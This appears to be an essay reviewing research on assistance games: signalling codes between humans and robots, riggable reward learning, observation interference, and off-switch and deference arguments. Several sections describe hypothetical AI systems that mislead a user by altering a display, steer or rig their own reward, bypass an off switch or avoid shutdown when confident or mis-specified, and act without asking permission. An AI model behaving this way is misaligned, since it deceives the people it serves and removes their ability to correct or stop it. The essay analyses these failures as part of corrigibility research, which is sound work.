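One simple policy for the human is "win-stay, lose-shift". If the last option succeeded, she suggests it again, and if it failed, she suggests another at random. This is a poor way to learn alone, because she abandons even the best option after a single failure. But the robot can always infer from her next suggestion whether the last round succeeded, so it can reconstruct every result and apply the best known learning strategy on her behalf.

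In the experiments, this human earned 3.5 points less reward with the robot's help than she would have by always using the best option. The best unaided learner fell 3.2 points short. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to their approximate training method. The robot's help raised her reward by 3.75 points when the robot had the right model of how she learned, but lowered her reward by 1.97 points when the robot assumed that she already knew the best option.

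They also proved a limit on what any robot can achieve. For a robot to choose a wrong option with probability at most f, the human's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits about which of the N options is best. For sixteen options and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. Among the policies they tested, those that revealed more information led to better results with the robot's help.

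In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan later called the advantage of an informative policy "pretty obvious". Chan gave more weight to the finding that a robot which ignores the human's learning may stop her from ever discovering what she likes. Chan also regretted the lack of data from real people, which seems the more serious limitation. All the simulated humans followed simple learning rules, and a robot trained for the wrong rule helped in some cases and did harm in others.

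### Codes that nothing holds in place

The human in this game could use an even simpler code, suggesting option 1 after every success and option 2 after every failure. Her suggestions would no longer depend on which option she favoured. A robot that knew the code could still learn as well as if it saw the results itself, so the code is optimal. The reverse code is also optimal.

If the human uses one code and the robot assumes the other, the result can be worse than no communication. For example, if two options succeed 80% and 30% of the time, but the robot records successes as failures and failures as successes, it will estimate success rates of 20% and 70% and settle on the worse option. Hadfield-Menell concludes that such codes can perform arbitrarily badly when the human and the robot disagree about the code, and may even minimise the human's reward.

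The cooking game is safer because tomatoes are useful only for soup. A code in which tomatoes meant "sandwich" would spoil the meal, so neither player has reason to expect it. Hadfield-Menell makes the same point about a version of the bandit game in which the human's choice takes effect. "Win-shift, lose-stay" would then make her repeat choices that had failed, so it would not be a sensible code. The players lose some reward because her choices must now both earn reward and inform the robot, but they are less likely to misunderstand each other.

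A drawback of communicative answers is that something outside the game, such as a common language, has to settle what they mean. The answers don't affect the reward themselves, so the reward gives no reason to prefer one code over the same code with its meanings swapped.

### Agreement in one round

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified games in which the players can work out a code from the task itself. Their robot reasons through a chain of four imagined players, each responding to the one before.

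- H0 is a human who works as if alone.
- R1 is a literal robot that expects H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic human who anticipates what R1 will infer and do.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot that expects H2, and it is the one that acts.

The example is a building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one more, followed by the robot. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the wide shape.

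H0 puts her block at the side if she wants the wide shape. If she wants the tall one, either block can go first, so she picks at random. When R1 sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape rises by Bayes' rule from 0.2 to only (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. Both moves lead to the tall shape, so H0 can't get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It applies whenever R1's initial belief in the wide shape is below 1/3, and assuming a more rational human doesn't raise the ceiling.

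H2 considers how R1 will respond, and she assumes that R1 sometimes errs. If R1 chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 1, her two moves have these expected rewards:

| H2 wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She now clearly prefers the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one. R3 expects this, so it can infer the goal from one block. If R1 never erred, both moves would earn 0 for the wide shape and 2 for the tall one, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either.

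The guarantee covers games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. In these games, no move by H2 is best for more than one goal, and signalling does not reduce the reward the pair can get. R3 and H2 then do as well as if the robot had known θ from the start, so no other pair of policies can do better over the whole game. The computation needed to check these conditions and find the code grows in proportion to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions.

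Alice's bell fails the first condition because it has only two signals, and each of the three pies needs its own. Adding a third signal would not help, because ringing doesn't affect the reward. H0 would ring at random, R1 would learn nothing, and H2 would be indifferent between the signals. The method develops a code from what people do when they are only trying to complete the task, so it has nothing to start from when actions are purely communicative.

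Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in the building game for many starting beliefs and levels of human rationality. R3 became nearly certain of the wide shape even from a starting belief of 0.01 if the human was rational enough, but she may need to be very reliable. With R1's β at 1, a block at the side raises R3's belief from 0.2 to 0.71 if the human's own β is 5, but only to 0.31 if it is 1.

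No people took part, and the benefit depends on what people would do. The next table gives the chance of building the right shape when the wide shape has a probability of 0.2 and neither player makes random errors.

| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Works as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Teaches | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot fails with the first human because she often starts the tall shape with a block at the side, which it takes as a request for the wide one. On average, it is the better choice only if more than half of its users teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have doubted pragmatic robots for this reason, but reply that such a robot gives the human more control whether or not its model of her is accurate. They are partly right in this game. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can put her first block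 elsewhere next time, if she realises that it caused the mistake, whereas nothing she does will make the literal robot build the wide shape.

### Learning a code by playing

Players who have many rounds together can also learn a code from experience. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, also in July 2026, measure their success by *assistance regret*. For a fraction α, it is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned).

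Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can in general guarantee an α above 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The proof uses the problem of choosing a few sets that together cover as many items as possible. Each human signal can stand for one assistant action, and each action suits some preferences, so the best code is the one whose actions together suit the most preferences. An added action is worth less if the others already suit the same preferences, and algorithms that exploit these diminishing returns can reach 1 − 1/e.

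This guarantee is weak for a small game. The best code for Alice's bell earns 8, and about 63% of that is 5.06, barely more than the 5 earned by ignoring the bell. With only 72 pairs of policies, it would be better to compare them all, so the guarantee matters only when there are too many pairs to compare.

The two players need different information. The human sees θ in every round and can work out afterwards what any pair of policies would have earned. The assistant sees both players' actions and the reward they received, which is more than most robots in assistance games see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot can't use past rewards, and the robot in the bandit game never sees them. To learn the reward, Alice's robot would have to find out after each dinner whether it had baked the right pie.

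The human does the planning for both. In each round, her algorithm uses the preferences so far to choose a pair of policies, one for her and one for the assistant, and she follows hers. The assistant has to learn its policy from the rewards, using a separate learning routine for each of her actions, such as one for a single ring and one for a double. Every time she changes the code, they lose reward until the assistant adapts. She should therefore change the code rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly.

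With these algorithms, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human can announce each change and specify the assistant's new policy, regret grows only as T^(1/2), and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

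The announcement is the agreed sequence of ordinary moves described earlier, which the players choose at random before the first round. With four possible moves and a million rounds, the sequence is 20 moves long, and the chance that it turns up by accident is below one in a million. This way of reaching the faster rate therefore requires the players to share a small code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players could reach that rate without one.

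Both rates also require that the sequence of preferences doesn't react to how the players behave. Suppose instead that an adversary chooses the preferences, and that there are three pies and two signals. Because the players choose their policies independently in each round, there is always some pie that they would get right at most half the time, and the adversary can make that pie the preferred one. The best fixed code in hindsight would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the players' average reward per round is lower by at least a sixth of the maximum, however long they play. The guarantee also wouldn't cover someone who isn't hostile, such as Alice, if she grew tired of whichever pie the robot had learned to bake.

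## Four assumptions behind the case for asking

The case for asking is that Alice's answers are evidence about θ, and having more evidence can't make the robot's decisions worse on average. A robot that maximises the shared reward will therefore ask whenever it expects the answer to raise that reward by more than asking lowers it. The same reasoning covers obedience. If Alice tells the robot to stop, she has probably seen that stopping is better, so the robot should let her stop it. This argument assumes, among other things, that a fixed θ describes what Alice wants, which is false if she grows tired of whichever pie the robot has learned to bake.

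This argument can fail if asking Alice about her preference changes it, if she has no settled preference to report, if the robot is wrong about which rewards are possible or how Alice responds, or if the robot has nothing left to learn.

### Questions that change the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. One reward function favours becoming a banker, which is easy and gives a reward of 10. The other favours becoming a doctor, which gives a reward of 1. The child adopts the reward function named by the first parent they ask.

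Suppose the parents always agree. There is then a fact for the child to discover, and either parent can reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*. For a history h of actions and observations, it satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment fixes how likely each reward function is, and the agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in.

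Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the child can't shift the odds by choosing whom to ask. Yet when the parents would disagree, its reward still depends on which of them it asked, so it doesn't learn any fact about the right career by asking.

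An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. For example, suppose a chess program plays white or black depending on a coin toss and normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward for losing. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns it the reward, but the program will reverse the rule because losing on purpose is easier.

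Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money on one side of the start and a stethoscope on the other. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the father stood nearer than the mother. The researchers compared the child's rule with a counterfactual rule, under which the right career is the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her.

| What the parents would say | Behaviour under the child's rule | Agent's own estimate | True reward | Reward under the counterfactual rule |
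|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent can predict that both parents would say "doctor". But until it asks, its rule gives each career a probability of 0.5, so the money counts for half of 10, and asking would only lower its estimate.

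A robot in an assistance game has no such incentive if its model is right. Chance fixes θ before the game begins, and a robot that can predict Alice's answer has already taken that evidence into account. The incentive returns if a designer defines the right pie as whatever Alice says she wants. Suppose she is equally likely to want apple or cherry, and half of all cherry pies burn. The right pie is worth 10 if it is apple and 5 on average if it is cherry, and the wrong pie is worth 0. A neutral question gets a true answer and leads to an average reward of 7.5. If the robot asks "Apple, as usual?", Alice says "yes" 90% of the time, whatever she wants. A robot that uses the designer's definition expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 from this leading question, so it asks it and gets an average reward of 4.75. A robot with the correct response model knows that the "yes" is no evidence of what she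 wants. It expects only 5 from the leading question, so it asks the neutral one.

Counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but gains nothing from it. But the designers must settle in advance what counts as asking and whose answer matters. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for assistance, since part of its appeal is that people can keep correcting the robot.

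### Misleading someone to learn what she wants

Even a robot with the right model and a fixed θ may have a reason to deceive. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which neither player sees everything. They define an assistant as interfering with observations when it could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the immediate reward but gave the human strictly more information.

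In their example, a woman chooses between two computers on which to run a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about the brand of the ordinary ones. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose a computer for her. Today both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant therefore alters the display to make one of them look like a graphics computer, and learns from her choice which type of processor she prefers. Altering the display changes neither the computers nor the immediate reward, so it can meet both conditions for a communicative action.

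The assistant's incentive to interfere depends on the woman choosing whichever machine looks better to her. If she instead used her choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean "I prefer graphics processors", the assistant would have no need to interfere. But nobody would do that without an agreement. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can send messages that convey everything they privately know, some optimal pair of policies needs neither interference nor a code.

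Those messages take no effort, and both players understand them perfectly. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice because real messages take effort and people misread them. Suppose answering a question lowers the woman's reward by 1 and getting the wrong brand lowers it by 0.2. A robot that counts only these losses will prefer the trick. Designers could include her objection to being deceived in the reward if they anticipated it.

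Withholding detail can also help someone who makes mistakes. In another of their examples, a person must choose between two settings of a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so a person who reads the summary values the better setting at its average, 4. If she chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 1, she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because with the manual she often errs when the better setting is worth only 1. A robot that simplifies its questions for this reason also decides what she gets to consider, even if the simplification seems harmless.

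### Does she have a reward function?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed utility function can represent human values, and names assistance games among the methods that assume one. Part of the argument comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes. If Alice can't rank a weekend with her mother against a weekend finishing her novel, a robot that watches her hesitate will infer that the two are worth about the same to her. But if they were exactly equal, adding a free lunch to one should make her prefer it, and she may still be unable to choose.

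Spizzirri also draws on David Hume's point that facts alone don't establish what ought to be. A choice can express a commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same in each case. Spizzirri thinks that assuming a utility function lies behind the choices doesn't remove this problem, because the assumption is itself a value judgment. Concepts such as consent may also change as AI systems spread. A user may agree to something only because an assistant has built up a rapport with her, and under a rule that equates consent with explicit approval, her agreement would count the same as free consent.

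One technical response is to keep several values separate and discard only options that another option beats on every value. Spizzirri replies that the system must still choose among the remaining options. It can weight the values, which puts them on a common measure again, or choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which becomes impractical when there are many decisions.

This matters little for choices about pies, but the objection seems right for decisions that set Alice's health against her independence. For those, asking her each time may be the best available policy, even though it doesn't scale. According to Spizzirri, the trap is specifications that have stopped changing, so the criticism applies less obviously to a robot that keeps asking than to one that learns a reward once. But the robot that keeps asking still assumes that some θ exists and revises only its belief about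 what θ is.

Hadfield-Menell takes a more modest view of the model's purpose. He told AXRP in 2021 that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, and that the real game involves many people, changing rewards and much missing information.

The case for asking still holds if preferences merely change over time. Suppose Alice's favourite pie has a 10% chance each month of changing to one of the other two. Her last answer is still right with probability 0.9 after one month and 0.815 after two. If asking reduces the reward by 1 and the right pie adds 10, a robot that considers only the next pie should ask again after two months, because it expects 9 if it asks and 8.15 if it doesn't. The problem is more serious if the robot's own behaviour changes her preferences. The robot could then get more reward by steering her towards pies that are easy to bake, and the model would need a rule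 for whether her current or future preferences should count.

She may also not know what she wants. If she is just inexperienced, she can find out first and then teach the robot, as in the bandit problem. If she is likely to stay unsure, she should avoid sounding surer than she is. Suppose she thinks she would enjoy apple with probability 0.6 and cherry with probability 0.4, and the robot could bake a half-and-half pie that gives a reward of 7 in either case. If she just says "apple", a robot that assumes she is certain bakes apple and gets an average reward of 6, but if she reports the probabilities, it bakes the mixed pie and gets 7. Some proposals therefore have her teach the robot a distribution over rewards, or a compromise between the likely ones, instead of a single best guess.

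### Becoming sure of the wrong thing

Suppose Alice wants rhubarb, which is not in Θ. The robot asks ten times over several weeks which of its three pies she would like. Cherry is the sourest, so she says "cherry" six times, "apple" three times and "blueberry" once. The robot's response model assumes that 90% of answers are correct and that the two possible errors are equally likely. Each "cherry" therefore multiplies the odds of cherry against apple by 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and each "apple" divides them by 18. The odds start at 0.2 to 0.5 and end at

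0.4 × 18³ ≈ 2,333 to 1.

The robot is now more than 99.9% sure of cherry. Its own model gives only about a 1 in 80 chance of six or fewer correct answers out of ten, so the answers are evidence that the model may be wrong. Bayes' rule doesn't take this into account because it only compares the values in Θ with one another, and cherry fits better than the other two. Even another "apple" would leave the odds at about 130 to 1 in favour of cherry, so one more answer can't change the robot's plan, and the robot calculates that the next question is worth nothing. Even an answer that was certain to be correct would be worth only about 0.004, so the robot will stop asking unless there is almost no penalty for doing so. A designer can add "none of these" to Θ, but must then decide how someone who wants none of them would answer.

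An error in the reward function can be worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a robot that chooses between two routes on a human's advice. The safe route is worth 1 and the risky one 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values the risky route at 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes the risky route whatever the human recommends. If θ is 1, the true result is −50, which happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

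Better answers would not help, because the robot would value the risky route at 54 even if the human convinced it that θ is 1. Letting her recommend a shutdown halfway along would not help either, because the faulty robot expects to lose by shutting down. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, she can recommend the safe route and shut down any robot that ignores her. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the place where the button works.

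The earlier theorems in favour of deference assume that the robot has the correct belief about θ, which Carey's faulty robots lack. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, likewise notes that robots in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' framework may ignore instructions if their prior is inaccurate or the human is less rational.

A robot could try to detect its own errors. Smitha Milli and colleagues propose that it obey the human for a trial period, check whether its model predicted the human's instructions, and defer permanently if it did not. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It sees the human make the same choice every time, so it concludes that its predictions are perfect and then always takes the bad action.

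Carey's probabilities are invented, so they don't show how common such failures would be, and a bug can defeat almost any safety method. But Carey seems right that people should be able to switch a robot off even if part of its prior or reward function is wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, though the robot would also need a reason to leave it in place.

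### The off switch as a request for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with three choices. It can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off, which is in effect asking for permission.

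Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, illustrates the game with a robot that might book Alice an expensive hotel. The robot thinks U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks, Alice approves only when U is positive. That happens 60% of the time, and U then averages 30, so asking is worth 18 on average. The robot therefore gains 8 by leaving her in control of the off switch. It would gain nothing from a switch that went off at random, because that wouldn't depend on U as her decision does.

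In general, a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain about U. The next table keeps the average at 10 and narrows the range. The last column assumes that Alice is equally likely to make the wrong decision whatever U is.

| Range of U | Value of acting at once | Value of asking, if Alice never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
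|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the robot is certain that the booking is good, so any chance that she would veto it by mistake is a reason to bypass her. Sometimes we would want the robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't ensure obedience by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. It would defer more, but the resulting loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

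Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

### When the robot has learned enough

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose a robot gives three utility functions equal probability and starts to pursue the first. People walk towards the shutdown button, and it infers that the first one is wrong. A compromise between the other two would achieve 5, while people left to themselves would achieve 7, because they know which one is right. The robot should then let them shut it down. But if it could avoid shutdown, find out which function is right and pursue that one, it might achieve 10, so its uncertainty gives it a reason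 to study people but not to let them stop it.

Making the robot's uncertainty impossible to resolve does not work, because if nothing people do is evidence about the right utility function, their reaching for the button isn't evidence either. The robot would average over the possible functions and act as if it had a single known one.

Defenders of assistance games reply that this robot may be doing the right thing. If the true function is among the three and the evidence is good, the robot will find it and stop asking because it knows the answers, and people will be better off than if they had shut it down. The danger comes from a robot that settles on a false function, as with rhubarb, so the objection reduces to the earlier one about a wrong prior.

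That reduction seems correct, but it doesn't make deference work as a safety measure. People want an off switch mainly in case the robot's prior is wrong, and a confident robot with a wrong prior has no reason to obey the switch. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so it has no reason to ask whether people want the paperclips.

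A more hopeful reply is that a robot won't fully know what people want for a long time, because people want many things and their wishes change. Their answers may therefore stay valuable for as far ahead as anyone needs to plan. This is plausible for a household robot, but it offers weaker protection against a very capable system, which could learn faster and could act now on the expectation of learning later.

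### When each player knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

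| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and requests permission only for modern code, they earn (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its reward. When it does ask, she can infer that the code is modern.

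Suppose they can exchange free messages first. If the human reports her version, the assistant can decide alone and run the code only when it matches. If the assistant reports the type of code, it can leave the decision to her. Either approach earns 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the human can report everything she observes, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant never asking permission, and that when the assistant can report everything it observes, some optimal pair has it always asking. A robot that gets better answers to its questions can therefore have less reason to ask for approval.

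Adding possible messages never lowers the reward of the best pair of policies, because the players can ignore them. But it can make the assistant defer to the human less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always asking permission to almost never asking. They use single-round games in which human feedback carries no penalty, and they leave open whether such examples are common in practice.

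### Would a trained network reason this way?

Shah, whose 2020 paper argued for assistance over reward learning, has given a different reason for not working on assistance. He would be more interested if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning and search. In deep learning, training searches for a program that scores well on the training examples, and that program does the reasoning. For the theory to apply, the program itself would have to track its uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by observing them. Training constrains only the program's behaviour on the training inputs, and many programs that behave the same way on those inputs would not reason like this. Hadfield-Menell made a related point on AXRP, saying that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself do much about the largest risks, because methods for tracking uncertainty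 were not good enough.

By 2026 there were more replies. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant used a network that learned to predict the person's goal, and after training the assistant could help without any search. REVOIR calculates the value of each question outside the language model, so it doesn't rely on the model having learned to do this. A language model can also propose intents that nobody listed in advance. Other work tries to do without a belief about θ, such as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which Shallow Review lists under *Assistance games, assistive agents*.

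These systems answer Shah's doubt only where designers have built in the belief or the calculation. Even REVOIR depends on a language model for its probabilities, and it seems to have stopped asking too early in the household tests. An ordinary chatbot may ask clarifying questions because people rated such replies highly in training, whether or not the answer would change what it does next. GPT-5.4-mini asked less when it reasoned more, and its answers barely improved, which gives some reason to think that better reasoning alone won't produce a model that asks when it should.
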